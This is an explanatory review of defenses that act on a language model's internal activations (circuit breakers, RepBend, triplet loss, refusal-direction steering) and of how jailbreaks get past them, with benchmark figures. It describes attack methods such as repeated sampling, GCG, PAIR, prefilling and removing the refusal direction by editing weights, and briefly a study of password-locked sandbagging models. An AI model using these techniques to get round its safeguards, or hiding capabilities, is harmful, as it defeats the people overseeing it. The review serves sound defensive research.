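# How defenses built on a language model's internal activations hold up against cheap, repeated black-box jailbreak attempts

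## Jailbreaks, internal activations and what an attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defenses into filters around a model, which read the request or the answer, and changes to the model itself. Some defenses act on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. The best known is representation rerouting, the main form of circuit breakers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that, on one model, this method kept the success rate of every attack tested below 10%, including attacks with full access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can simply send the same request many times, with or without small random changes, until an answer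 gets through.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In safety fine-tuning, these examples pair harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that this step blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on common benchmarks. Safety fine-tuning also makes the model refuse some harmless requests, an error researchers call false refusal or over-refusal.

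Reinforcement learning often follows, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, write that the company long trained its models to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. They call the result brittle because such training teaches a model when to refuse but not what a dangerous answer looks like. OpenAI's o3 model refused one technical question, yet fully answered a version that asked for the same information with less sign of bad intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a severely unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, the new reward made a model safer on ambiguous requests and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious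 requests.

Neither kind of training removes what the model knows. Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training adds a tendency to refuse, but that anyone who gets past that tendency can still reach the internal states that produce harmful answers. This is why they work on activations.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a system break its developer's rules. This differs from a prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions that make the system act against its user.

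### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector.

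Each layer makes two additions to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token's vector separately. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

x′ = x + a + m

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because the contributions simply add up, an experimenter can isolate one component and alter it without touching the others, a property on which *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) builds its analysis. The activation of a token at a given layer is the value of its vector there. An exchange of 100 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 therefore produces 3,200 such vectors, or about 13 million numbers.

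After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes this step formally. The software around the model usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse a request one time and answer the same request another time.

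To compare two activations, researchers often use cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way and ignores their length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and |u| is the length of u. The vector u = (3, 4) has length 5. Its cosine similarity with (6, 8) is 1, because (6, 8) is the same vector doubled. Its similarity with (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Its dot product with (−4, 3) is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the two vectors are at right angles. Representation rerouting trains the model to push the cosine similarity between its activations for harmful text and its activations for that text before training toward 0.

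A direction is a vector whose length is ignored. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common method to find one: average the activations for requests the model should refuse, then subtract the average for harmless requests. Suppose the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) has a dot product of 7 with r, which is how far it extends along that direction. Subtracting 7r leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Adding a positive multiple of r would increase that component instead. The difference between two averages may not affect the model's behavior, so researchers add or subtract the direction while the model runs and check whether it refuses more or less.

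### Three levels of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) defines three levels of access. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, weights, activations and gradients, which show how the model's outputs would change if its inputs or weights changed slightly. A black-box attacker with output scores can only send inputs, but receives the model's scores for possible next tokens along with its text. The most restricted attacker can only send inputs and receives only text.

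Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 3 has white-box access to it, while someone typing into a commercial chat service normally sees only text. At the middle level, the attacker also sees scores, which are useful because they show partial progress. If a change of wording makes a refusal slightly less probable, the attacker can see this in the scores even though the model still refuses. With text alone, the attacker would see two refusals and couldn't tell that the new wording had come closer to working.

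An attacker who sees only text cannot observe the activations that a representation-level defense changes. This rules out some attacks, but the attacker still needs only one input that produces a harmful answer, and finding one doesn't require knowing how the defense changed the activations.

### Following a gradient, or guessing

Gradient-based attacks rely on white-box access. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method that appends a short string of tokens to a harmful request and tunes the string to make the model more likely to open its answer by agreeing. It tries to minimize −log p(t | x), where p(t | x) is the probability the model assigns to the agreeable opening t given the full prompt x. The algorithm uses the gradient of this quantity to choose candidate token swaps, tries a batch of them, keeps a good one and repeats.

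Even a failed step therefore gives the attacker a gradient to follow. But the attack takes a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-center processor to produce a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, and figures from Nasr and colleagues imply about 256,000 queries to the target for one short string. Gradients are also poorly suited to text, because a token can't be changed slightly the way an image can, and a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways. For these reasons, Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded in 31.8% of cases against Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, so a defense can hold up well against GCG partly because the attack is weak.

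Repeated guessing exploits the randomness in how the model picks its words. The attacker sends the request, perhaps with random alterations, reads the answer and tries again. A failed guess gives no hint about how to improve the next one, but guessing requires very little skill and no access to the model's weights or gradients. Because no guess depends on the result of another, a script can send thousands at the same time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that safety tests which allow only one or a handful of attempts understate the real risk for this reason.

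Sending the same request repeatedly can also compete with more elaborate jailbreaks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, drawing 50 answers to each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, the best method reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful, which makes 83% a poor estimate of how often the model would give dangerous help. The comparison is more persuasive as evidence that elaborate jailbreaks may owe much of their success to the number of tries.

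### Counting successes

The usual measure of how well jailbreaks work is attack success rate (ASR). It can mean the share of individual attempts that succeed, but more often it means the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got what they wanted. That second figure depends heavily on how many tries the attacker had at each request, so researchers write ASR@1 for one try and ASR@N for N tries.

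Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, the most common source of requests in this field. The benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text alone and 110 that include an image, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. The team drew on the usage policies of four AI companies and tried to leave out requests that most people would make for innocent reasons. An answer counts as a success if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even if it does so badly, so malicious code with bugs still counts. This separates whether the safeguards held from how capable the model is.

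For efficiency, HarmBench has the model choose the most probable token at every step instead of sampling at random. Each test prompt therefore gets one fixed answer, and repeating the prompt doesn't change it. An evaluation run this way cannot detect a harmful answer that appears once in every few hundred random samples.

There are too many answers to read by hand, so an automated judge, usually another language model, labels each one as harmful or not. The HarmBench judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on the validation set. A cruder method, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, agreed 69.9% of the time.

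The choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any disguise. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a single success. They then drew 100 answers to each request at an ordinary level of randomness:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
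|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by hand | about 42% |

Much of the spread comes from incoherent answers that contain neither a refusal nor any help. But even the lowest figure is well above zero, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis, based on one small model and 50 requests.

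Judge errors weigh most heavily on defenses that seem nearly perfect. If a fraction α of answers is truly harmful, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose a defense lets through 2% of attacks and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The measured rate is then 6.7%, and most of it is error.

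Repetition makes false alarms a bigger problem, because one wrongly flagged answer among thousands is enough to count a jailbreak as successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on 1,437. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance. Because the audit covers only answers that one judge had already flagged, it provides little evidence about accuracy on plain refusals, which are far more common. It is still directly relevant to high-volume attacks, which collect such borderline answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which repeats randomly varied versions of a request until one works, had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The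 audit included no models with representation-level defenses. Representation rerouting, one such defense, tends to make a model produce gibberish when it starts a harmful answer, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises the possibility that judges are even less accurate on such text.

Scoring one answer per request therefore misses rare failures, while scoring thousands with a careless judge adds false ones. Evaluations of most published defenses have mainly had the first problem. Nasr and colleagues found that developers usually test against fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose optimizer such as GCG with little compute. Real attackers can automate their attempts and run them in parallel, as Feng and colleagues stress, and need only one success. This leaves open whether a defense tested mostly on single attempts and gradient attacks can survive thousands of crude ones.

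## How representation rerouting works and what its authors reported

Before 2024, developers mostly defended a model by filtering its inputs and outputs or by training it against particular attacks. According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker can get around both defenses by finding an input that the filter or the training did not anticipate. Representation rerouting instead changes the activations that accompany a harmful answer, so that the text breaks down when the model begins to write one. The researchers tested the method mainly on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

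### The training procedure

Training starts with two copies of the same chat model. One copy stays frozen as a reference for how the original model represents text. The other is given LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and training adjusts only these. Both copies process the same text, and the algorithm compares their activations.

The texts come from a harmful set and a retain set. For the harmful set, the researchers prompted a language model without safety training to write short harmful requests and answers on a wide range of topics. They discarded examples whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench, their planned test benchmark. The retain set contains text the model should keep handling as before: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, refusals of harmful requests.

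At each step, the algorithm draws examples from both sets and computes a loss for each, a number that training tries to reduce. Let h be a token's activation in the frozen copy and h′ its activation in the copy under training. For harmful text, the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. When training begins, the two copies are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1. The loss reaches 0 once the two activations are at right angles, and pushing them further apart doesn't lower it any more. For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

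L_r = |h − h′|

The total loss at step t of T is

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

where α is a constant. Early in training, nearly all the weight falls on disrupting harmful text. The balance then shifts gradually until both losses count equally at the last step.

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. Halfway through, at step 75, c_s is therefore 7.5 and c_r is 2.5. Suppose a harmful token had the activation (3, 4) in the original model and now has (5, 0). The cosine similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. Suppose also that a harmless token has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), a distance of 0.5. The total loss is

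7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75

The algorithm adjusts the adapters to lower this number. If the harmful activation moved to (5, −3.75), its dot product with (3, 4) would be 15 − 15 = 0, and only the 1.25 from the harmless token would remain. At the first step, the same drift in the harmless token would have added less than 0.02 to the loss, so early training can disturb harmless text while barely raising the loss. The growing weight on the retain loss corrects this later.

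The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to both the user's and the assistant's text in the harmful set. They put adapters in every layer up to 20. Training took about 20 minutes on one data-center processor, and the finished model needs no extra computation when people use it.

Representation rerouting grew out of RMU, an earlier technique that makes a model unlearn dangerous knowledge by pushing its activations toward one fixed random direction. On Llama 3, training with the RMU loss failed to converge. On Mistral, it gave a lower average attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10 (7.1 against 7.5). Zou and colleagues chose the cosine loss because it trained stably and kept the model useful.

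A rerouted model often produces meaningless text instead of an ordinary refusal. Zou and colleagues give an example in which the answer opens agreeably, starts on its first instruction and then turns into a run of end-of-text markers. In one experiment, they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and compared the rerouted model's activations with those of the original model. The two diverged sharply from layer 10 onward while the model was still reading the supplied text. When the researchers disguised a key word, Mistral's activations changed only after it had begun to write. They say that models under attack commonly start on harmful content, then switch to meaningless text before revealing anything useful. How well the defense works therefore depends partly on how early the answer breaks down.

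### Why training keeps the answers and drops the requests

Llama 3 already refuses most plainly harmful requests. If every answer in the harmful set came with its request, the request would tend to trigger the model's refusal mechanism, and the activations would poorly represent a successful jailbreak. The researchers therefore removed requests from the harmful set and kept the answers. Without a request to trigger a refusal, the model processes the harmful text as its own reply, which is closer to its state after a successful jailbreak.

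On Llama 3, adding such examples reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. The researchers kept them in the set so that rerouting would not damage ordinary refusals.

None of this training data has to contain a jailbreak, so Zou and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic. They argue that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that produced it. A developer then only has to cover the kinds of answer the model should never give, which is a far shorter list than the inputs that might produce them. They also point out that a model writes its answer over many steps and that an attacker has to keep control through all of them, which gives the defense many chances to interfere.

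The argument depends on two assumptions. The harmful set needs no examples of attacks, but it has to cover the kinds of harm that attackers will ask for. Harmful text in an unusual form also has to produce activations close enough to those of the plain text in training. The researchers tested the first assumption by splitting their data into six categories of harm, training a separate model on each, and attacking each model with requests from all six. Protection was strong within the training category, and protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category such as harmful and illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime alone. Protection carried over more evenly on Mistral.

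### The 2024 results

The main test used HarmBench requests, sent both unmodified and through nine attacks. Some of the attacks use only text. The manual attack uses jailbreaks that people wrote and shared, and the multilingual attack translates the request. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers. TAP-Transfer sends prompts that a similar search found on another model, and AutoDAN also generates its prompts automatically.

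Other attacks need more control. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, which some commercial services allow. GCG and the embedding attack both need gradients. The embedding attack optimizes the vectors that enter the first layer, and these vectors need not correspond to real tokens. The activation attack adds a direction to the model's activations at several layers to suppress refusal. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

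| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Manual | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Multilingual | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
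| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Rerouting lowered every figure in the table, cutting the average by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. Most of the drop on Llama 3 came from the four attacks that need more access than an ordinary chat window gives: GCG, prefilling, the embedding attack and the activation attack. These averaged about 75% before rerouting and 6% after. The other six rows averaged about 13% before and 2.4% after. Rerouting had less to prevent there because Llama 3 was already fairly resistant to text-only attacks in this test.

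PAIR, a black-box attack, was the most successful attack against the rerouted Mistral model, succeeding for 23.3% of requests. TAP-Transfer, also black-box, succeeded for 17.5%, and GCG, which uses the model's gradients, for 11.2%. On the rerouted Llama 3, PAIR again beat GCG, but TAP-Transfer did not. One likely reason for PAIR's advantage is that GCG aims only for an agreeable opening, and rerouting can allow that opening but still break the text that follows. PAIR's second model works from whole answers and can keep trying new wordings to find one that produces a useful answer. The results don't support the idea that a defense able to stop GCG will also stop text-only attacks that look weaker.

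Zou and colleagues compared their rerouted Mistral model with R2D2, a Mistral-based model that the HarmBench team had trained specifically against GCG. R2D2 did better against GCG and translated requests, with attack success rates of 7.8% and 4.7%. But PAIR succeeded against it for 59.9% of requests and TAP-Transfer for 68.7%, and its MT-Bench score was 6.0, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary Mistral model. Rerouting lowered MT-Bench scores much less, to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3, although both models refused somewhat more harmless requests.

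The team also tested rerouting on models that accept images or use software tools. They gave a version of Mistral that accepts images 133 harmful combinations of text and image, using gradients to alter each image so that the model would comply. Rerouting reduced the attack's success rate from 91.0% to 14.3%. They also wrote 100 requests for Llama 3, acting as an agent, to take harmful actions through software tools. The model complied with 58% of these before rerouting and 8% after. When the researchers forced its answer to begin with a tool call, it complied with 82% before rerouting and 14% after.

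### Cygnet

Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations, had the strongest results in the paper. Every attack in the table scored 0.0% against it except the embedding attack, which scored 7.9%, for an average of 0.8%. Zou and colleagues say Cygnet reduces harmful output by roughly two orders of magnitude, although the averages of 38.1% and 0.8% differ by a factor of about 48. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on general benchmarks.

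Gray Swan, where several of the paper's authors worked, offered Cygnet through a free chat page and a paid API starting in July 2024. On its product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* (2024), the company says that no existing model, including Cygnet, can guarantee absolute safety. Because Cygnet combines several techniques, its near-perfect scores don't show how much rerouting contributes. Most later studies have instead used the models with rerouting alone, which anyone can download. The Llama 3 version is *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*.

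### Limits of the 2024 tests

Zou and colleagues chose their training settings by testing against static attacks (fixed prompts prepared in advance) from a separate part of HarmBench. This is a reasonable way to avoid tuning on the final test, but it also means that no attacker was responding to the defense while they developed it. The researchers claim robustness only for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and receives one answer. A person using a chat service can build up to a harmful request over several turns.

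The table also doesn't measure repeated attempts at the same request, although both models still complied with a few plain requests. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, small even in 2024, so these results don't show how rerouting would perform on the much larger systems in use now.

### RepBend: pushing further and grouping harmful activations

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, kept the arrangement of one frozen and one trained copy but changed the loss. Their method, RepBend, minimizes

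L = ½|v_s| − α|v_u| − β cos(A) + γ KL

Here v_s is the change in the model's activations for safe text and v_u the change for unsafe text. The first term plays the same role as the retain loss in rerouting. The second falls as the activations for unsafe text move away from their original values and, unlike the cosine loss, has no lower limit. The third measures how similar the activations for different harmful requests are. Raising this similarity is supposed to produce one consistent refusal instead of varied gibberish. The KL term penalizes changes from the original model's next-token probabilities for safe text, which helps preserve its normal behavior. RepBend applies the harmful part of the loss from layer 20 onward.

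Yousefpour and colleagues tested the result on five collections of black-box jailbreaks and plain requests and on three attacks that need more access. The average success rate fell from 60.64% to 3.25% on Mistral and from 34.00% to 3.13% on Llama 3. The public rerouted models averaged 11.70% and 7.96%. The averages for Llama 3 look different when separated by type of access:

| Defense on Llama 3 8B | Black-box tests | Attacks needing more access |
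|---|---|---|
| None | 14.11% | 67.15% |
| Rerouting, public model | 6.64% | 10.17% |
| Rerouting, retrained by the RepBend team | 2.90% | 17.99% |
| NPO | 1.08% | 26.53% |
| RepBend | 3.00% | 3.33% |

On the black-box tests, RepBend was no better than the team's retrained version of rerouting. Its advantage came from attacks that require more than chat access. NPO, which trains the model's outputs away from harmful examples and has no loss on activations, had the best black-box result, though it refused many more harmless requests. These results do not show that working on activations is better than training on outputs against an attacker who sees only text.

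In the same experiments, Yousefpour and colleagues sent plain HarmBench requests, with no attack applied, to the public rerouted Llama 3 and recorded successes for 13.44% of them. Zou and colleagues had reported 1.2% in 2024. Yousefpour and colleagues also recorded a higher rate for the undefended model, 22.19% against 12.4%, so the choice of requests or the test setup may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to leave some doubt about the 2024 figures.

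Another embedding attack succeeded against the RepBend version of Llama 3 for 39.06% of HarmBench requests. Yousefpour and colleagues also found that RepBend was sensitive to its training settings and that the model relearned harmful content when they fine-tuned it on unsafe data. Another team tested the public RepBend version of Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured 49% accuracy, compared with 75% for the original model. The Mistral version showed no such loss.

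### The triplet loss: separating harmful from harmless

That test comes from Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They observe that rerouting moves harmful activations away from where they used to be but has no term that keeps them away from the model's activations for harmless text. RepBend groups the harmful activations together but has no such term either. Their defense adds one by using a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

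ReLU(d(h′, m) − d(h′, h) + k)

For harmful text, h′ is the new activation, h is the original one, m is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch, and k is a constant margin. If h′ is 4 units from m and 10 from h, and k is 8, the loss is 4 − 10 + 8 = 2. The loss reaches 0 once h′ is at least 8 units closer to m than to h, so training does not keep pushing h′ away from h without limit, as RepBend's does. A matching loss for harmless text keeps each activation near its original value and away from the harmful average.

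Rerouting is a simple case of the same family. If the distance between two activations is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and training penalizes distances below 1, the loss is ReLU(1 − (1 − cos)), which simplifies to ReLU(cos).

Simko and colleagues also trained a second version of their defense on harder examples. They inserted a small network at a randomly chosen layer, trained it to make the model produce harmful answers, and added the resulting activations to the harmful set. This version was therefore trained on activations that harmful text alone would not produce.

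They tested these models with the embedding attack and with REINFORCE-GCG, a newer variant of GCG. Two automated judges scored the answers: the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, which gives a graded score for harmfulness. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Defense | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
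| None | 100.0% | 90.2% | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Rerouting | 90.2% | 29.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Triplet loss | 65.9% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Triplet loss, harder examples | 75.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

In their introduction, Simko and colleagues report that the success rate of embedding attacks fell from 29% to 5% and that of REINFORCE-GCG from 14% to 0%. Those two improvements were measured with different judges and on different versions of the defense. The HarmBench judge still counted 75.6% of embedding attacks as successful against the version that scored 4.9% under StrongREJECT. The researchers think the HarmBench judge often counts an answer as successful because of its harmful opening, even when the rest is incoherent, which is the kind of text these defenses produce. The zero for REINFORCE-GCG comes from one attempt at each of 80 requests, so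 it is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%.

Embedding attacks succeeded more often with a few extra attempts. The researchers ran the attack in six configurations and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Against rerouting, a single configuration succeeded for about 7% of requests on average by StrongREJECT's scoring, while at least one of the six succeeded for 29.3%. The triplet loss helped less on Mistral. By StrongREJECT's scoring, embedding attacks there succeeded for 34.2% of requests against the triplet model and 41.5% against rerouting, but the HarmBench judge rated the triplet model as more vulnerable.

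All of these attacks need access to the model's internals, so their results provide little direct evidence about an outsider who sends text. Simko and colleagues made a measurement closer to that case. They took 159 HarmBench requests with harmful answers and made altered versions, some with random formatting changes like those in Best-of-N and others translated into one of five languages. They then compared how far each defense moves the activations of the altered text with how far it moves those of the plain text, as a ratio. A ratio near 1 would mean the defense affects both about equally.

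For each request, they kept the altered version with the lowest ratio. With rerouting, these ratios averaged 0.63 by ordinary distance and 0.49 by cosine distance. The triplet loss with harder examples reached 0.80 and 0.70. Rerouting therefore carries over to altered text, but in the worst cases it moves the activations only about half to two-thirds as far. This is the most direct test here of the assumption that harmful text produces similar activations whatever its form, and it supports that assumption only in part. However, the ratios don't measure success rates, and a smaller shift may still be enough to disrupt an answer.

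### A blocked ability that remains in the model

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that rerouting blocks access to an ability without removing it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied how to uncover skills that a model hides during testing. They trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when a password was present, then applied rerouting to the activations that occur without it.

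With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of its level before rerouting. Removing the rerouting adapter restored the original password lock, but this was almost guaranteed, because training the adapter left the underlying weights unchanged. The accuracy with the password is better evidence that the knowledge remains, since it shows that the rerouted model can still use it. RepBend models relearn harmful content after fine-tuning, which also suggests that the knowledge remains, although relearning could also involve new knowledge.

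The blocked ability was hard to recover. Le and colleagues replaced an activation's component along a chosen direction with its value when the password is present. This recovered 99% of the lost accuracy on models with only the password lock, but −11% on the rerouted models, leaving accuracy slightly lower than with no intervention. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. More complex fixed edits recovered at most 2%, even when they closely reproduced the unlocked model's activations. The researchers attribute this to rerouting acting again at every token, so that later layers undo a repair made in earlier ones.

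The researchers repeated the test on another team's rerouted model. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. Rerouting had left the knowledge readable in a single token but disrupted the longer text that a harmful answer usually requires.

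These tests used multiple-choice questions and edited activations directly, so they do not measure resistance to jailbreaks. Le and colleagues limit their conclusion to fixed edits, which apply the same change to every input. They note that embedding attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

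## Defenses built on the refusal direction and on perturbed activations

Representation rerouting disrupts the activations that accompany harmful text, while another group of defenses works on the activations that lead a model to refuse. They build on a 2024 finding that, in many chat models, changing the activations along one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. Developers can use that direction to make a model refuse more reliably, but anyone with the model's weights can use it to stop the model from refusing.

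### Finding the direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the request and the model's answer. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones to get a candidate refusal direction, r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless. They then tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one whose removal best stopped refusals and whose addition best caused them, provided it changed little else.

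To add the direction, they applied x′ = x + r to every token at the layer where they had found r. To remove it, they applied

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

to every token at every layer, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Removal has to cover every layer because a later layer could otherwise write the same component back.

Removing the refusal direction tests whether models need it to refuse. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward, they refused much less often, and many of their answers were unsafe. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. With it added, models also refused harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

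Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and do not claim to have found the best way to extract such a direction. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence.

### Why one direction is also a weak point

The removal can be made permanent by editing the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, Arditi and colleagues computed

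W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

so that the model can no longer write anything along r̂. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this costs less than $5 in computing and requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench requests, the edit succeeded 79.2% of the time against Qwen 7B, about as often as GCG, which has to optimize a new string for each request. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 79.9% without it. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

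An attacker who can only send text can still get an effect similar to editing the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues found one adversarial suffix that reduced a small Qwen model's activation along the refusal direction to roughly its level for harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

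Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) extended this analysis to three models and four attacks in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They measured how successful prompts from each attack shifted the model's activations. On average, the shift pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict, for the text-only attack PAIR as well as for GCG. When they restored the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This second result is ambiguous because adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it would probably block an attack that had worked in some other way too.

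### Steering toward refusal at run time

The most direct defense adds the refusal direction while the model is answering. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) write this as

h′ = h + λr

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and λ sets the strength. Nobody has to retrain the model, and the extra computation is one vector addition per layer. The drawback is that the same push reaches every request. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) measured the effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous and found that refusal steering and related methods raised refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

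Some developers adjust the vector, for example by subtracting the part associated with false refusals, but still add it to every request. Others add it only when an activation looks sufficiently like those of known harmful requests. Sheng and colleagues consider both approaches too dependent on hand-made rules. AlphaSteer instead replaces the fixed vector with one calculated from the activation itself:

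h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ has to map harmless activations to nearly zero and harmful ones to r. The method first finds directions in which harmless activations have almost no component, then fits Δ within those directions. In a simplified example, harmless activations always have the form (a, 0), r is (0.6, 0.8), and Δ multiplies r by the activation's second number. When λ is 1, a harmless activation of (5, 0) doesn't change, while a harmful one of (3, 1) has r added to it and becomes (3.6, 1.8).

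In the example, a disguise that moved the harmful activation to (3, 0.1) would make the push a tenth as strong. AlphaSteer therefore depends on disguised harmful requests producing different activations from harmless ones. Sheng and colleagues report that it beat earlier steering methods on a wide range of jailbreaks while largely preserving the model's abilities.

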